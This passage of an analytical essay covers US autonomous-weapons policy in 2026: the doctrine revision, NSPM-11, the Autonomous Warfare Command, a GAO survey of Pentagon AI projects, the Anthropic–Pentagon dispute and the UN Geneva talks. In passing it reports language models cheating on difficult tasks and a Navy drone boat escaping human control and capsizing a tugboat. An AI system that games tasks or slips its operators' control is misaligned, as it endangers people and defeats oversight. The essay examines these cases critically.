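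### The pressures of 2026

The American military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that a person now initiates actions, and it expects future systems in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. According to NDTV, it adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI and states that automation does not replace human thinking. The prediction about autonomous systems appears in a chapter on the future and authorises no weapon, but it shows what the planners are preparing for. The public can't check the wording because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

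On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a new review every year. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report, and there was still no news of its release by early December. As far as the public knows, the 2023 text still applies.

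The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, so the requirement covers distribution shift. But it also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and lets them decide which barriers are unnecessary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could signal a major change in policy.

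Some senators want to put part of the directive into law, where a defence secretary could not rewrite it. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but it defines that phrase no better than the directive does. Although Horowitz trusts the military, he favours a law that makes people central to decisions about force.

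In late September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that Hegseth will propose a commander to the president by 7 January. Creating the command takes legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* questions whether it has the votes. Without legislation, according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers.

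MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports the command's organisers as saying that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, and that nobody will declare a system ready "on paper". Real use is a better test than a desert demonstration, and soldiers will soon reject a drone that turns back on them. But a unit counts the tanks it destroys more reliably than the tractors it destroys by mistake. If the army scores systems by combat performance and nobody investigates mistaken strikes, it will favour drones that attack readily, much as the AlphaDogfight scoring favoured pilots that ignored collisions.

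Hegseth has also given officials a reason to be less careful. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November on weapons that bring down unauthorised drones, many of them near American bases. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, but the instruction as reported covers only delays and denials. An official therefore creates a record against himself by refusing a request, but not by approving one too quickly, unless an accident follows, such as the weapon hitting a light aircraft.

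Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes the remark. He could be right about a particular weapon in a particular war, because soldiers also die when their army lacks something the enemy has, and enemy jamming keeps adding to the pressure for drones that need no operator. But making this a general rule means deciding that delay is the greater risk before anyone has measured how imperfect the alignment is.

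### What the Pentagon's own projects report

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The surveyed projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. One official answered for each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo that cover areas such as oversight and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

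Testing is meant to find risks, so the six teams that found them are not necessarily a cause for concern. A team that reports none may have a safe product or may not have looked. The answers about alignment and monitoring are more troubling, because an armed force cannot hold back a weapon for being unpredictable if nobody is watching how it behaves. However, the sample is so small that even if the GAO had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects. KJZZ also reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets and that some projects were at an early stage.

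The GAO also looked at the office that is supposed to help these teams. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

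This matters for weapons because the directive requires the three senior reviewers to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that its AI will be consistent with the same plan. The plan was 45 per cent unfinished. Some of the missing work may have little to do with weapons. But Horowitz's trust in the military depends on people who do this kind of checking, and the Pentagon has been slow to hire them. It also quickly cut the staff who might have noticed the school in Minab.

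Unpredictable machines can harm their own side. Hehir writes that in a Navy test, a drone boat escaped human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and that the Coast Guard rescued the captain. At 30 knots, a boat covers one and a half nautical miles in that time. The directive excludes unarmed craft, so it did not apply to the drone boat if the boat was unarmed.

One accident, which Hehir mentions in an opinion piece favouring binding limits, can't show how often such boats fail. Tests are meant to expose faults like this, and the Navy has good reason to fix one that sinks its own tugs. Horowitz's argument is strongest in cases like this, where there are witnesses, a damaged vessel and a captain who can complain. But if a drone hits the wrong van far behind enemy lines, its operators may know only that they lost its signal.

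### A supplier that refused

The military also depends on companies that may be reluctant too. Anthropic supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the dispute became public in February 2026.

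Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. The evidence on language models supports his first argument, because they often cheat on difficult tasks and a change of wording can greatly alter their decisions in war games. That evidence does not settle what other kinds of programs could do, such as a classifier that recognises only tanks. His argument that people should make the final decision resembles Asaro's, and better models would not address it.

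The government's case rests on a different sort of unpredictability. If a company can alter or switch off a model, soldiers may lose a tool in the middle of a battle because its maker objects to the war. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary waivers. The case is also democratic, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. These arguments are serious against a supplier with a hidden off switch, but weaker against one that states its limits in the contract, because commanders can plan around limits they know.

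Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

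Even a company that wins in court can withhold only its own product. The memorandum orders agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers, so a refusal stops a weapon only if every other supplier also refuses or has a noticeably worse model.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In early September 2026 they met in Geneva to work on a draft, and on the last day *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that they would agree. The Washington Post later reported the outcome. The United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Adevărul adds that the two delegations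 pressed for changes for about 15 hours behind closed doors, and that a requirement for the weapons to work predictably and safely was also dropped.

If armed forces would refuse unpredictable weapons anyway, a rule against them should constrain the United States very little. American opposition to such a rule is therefore some evidence that armed forces would not refuse them, though a government may willingly avoid these weapons and still not want foreign courts or rivals to judge whether it has. The American delegation has long objected to the word "control" in texts of such rules, and the 2023 directive dropped several uses of it. Russia's opposition also gives American planners a reason to doubt that a rule would restrain anyone but themselves.

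Despite those doubts, governments agreed at their next meeting, on 21 November, to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Experts now have two years to write the text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be binding. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating about a year before the experts finish.
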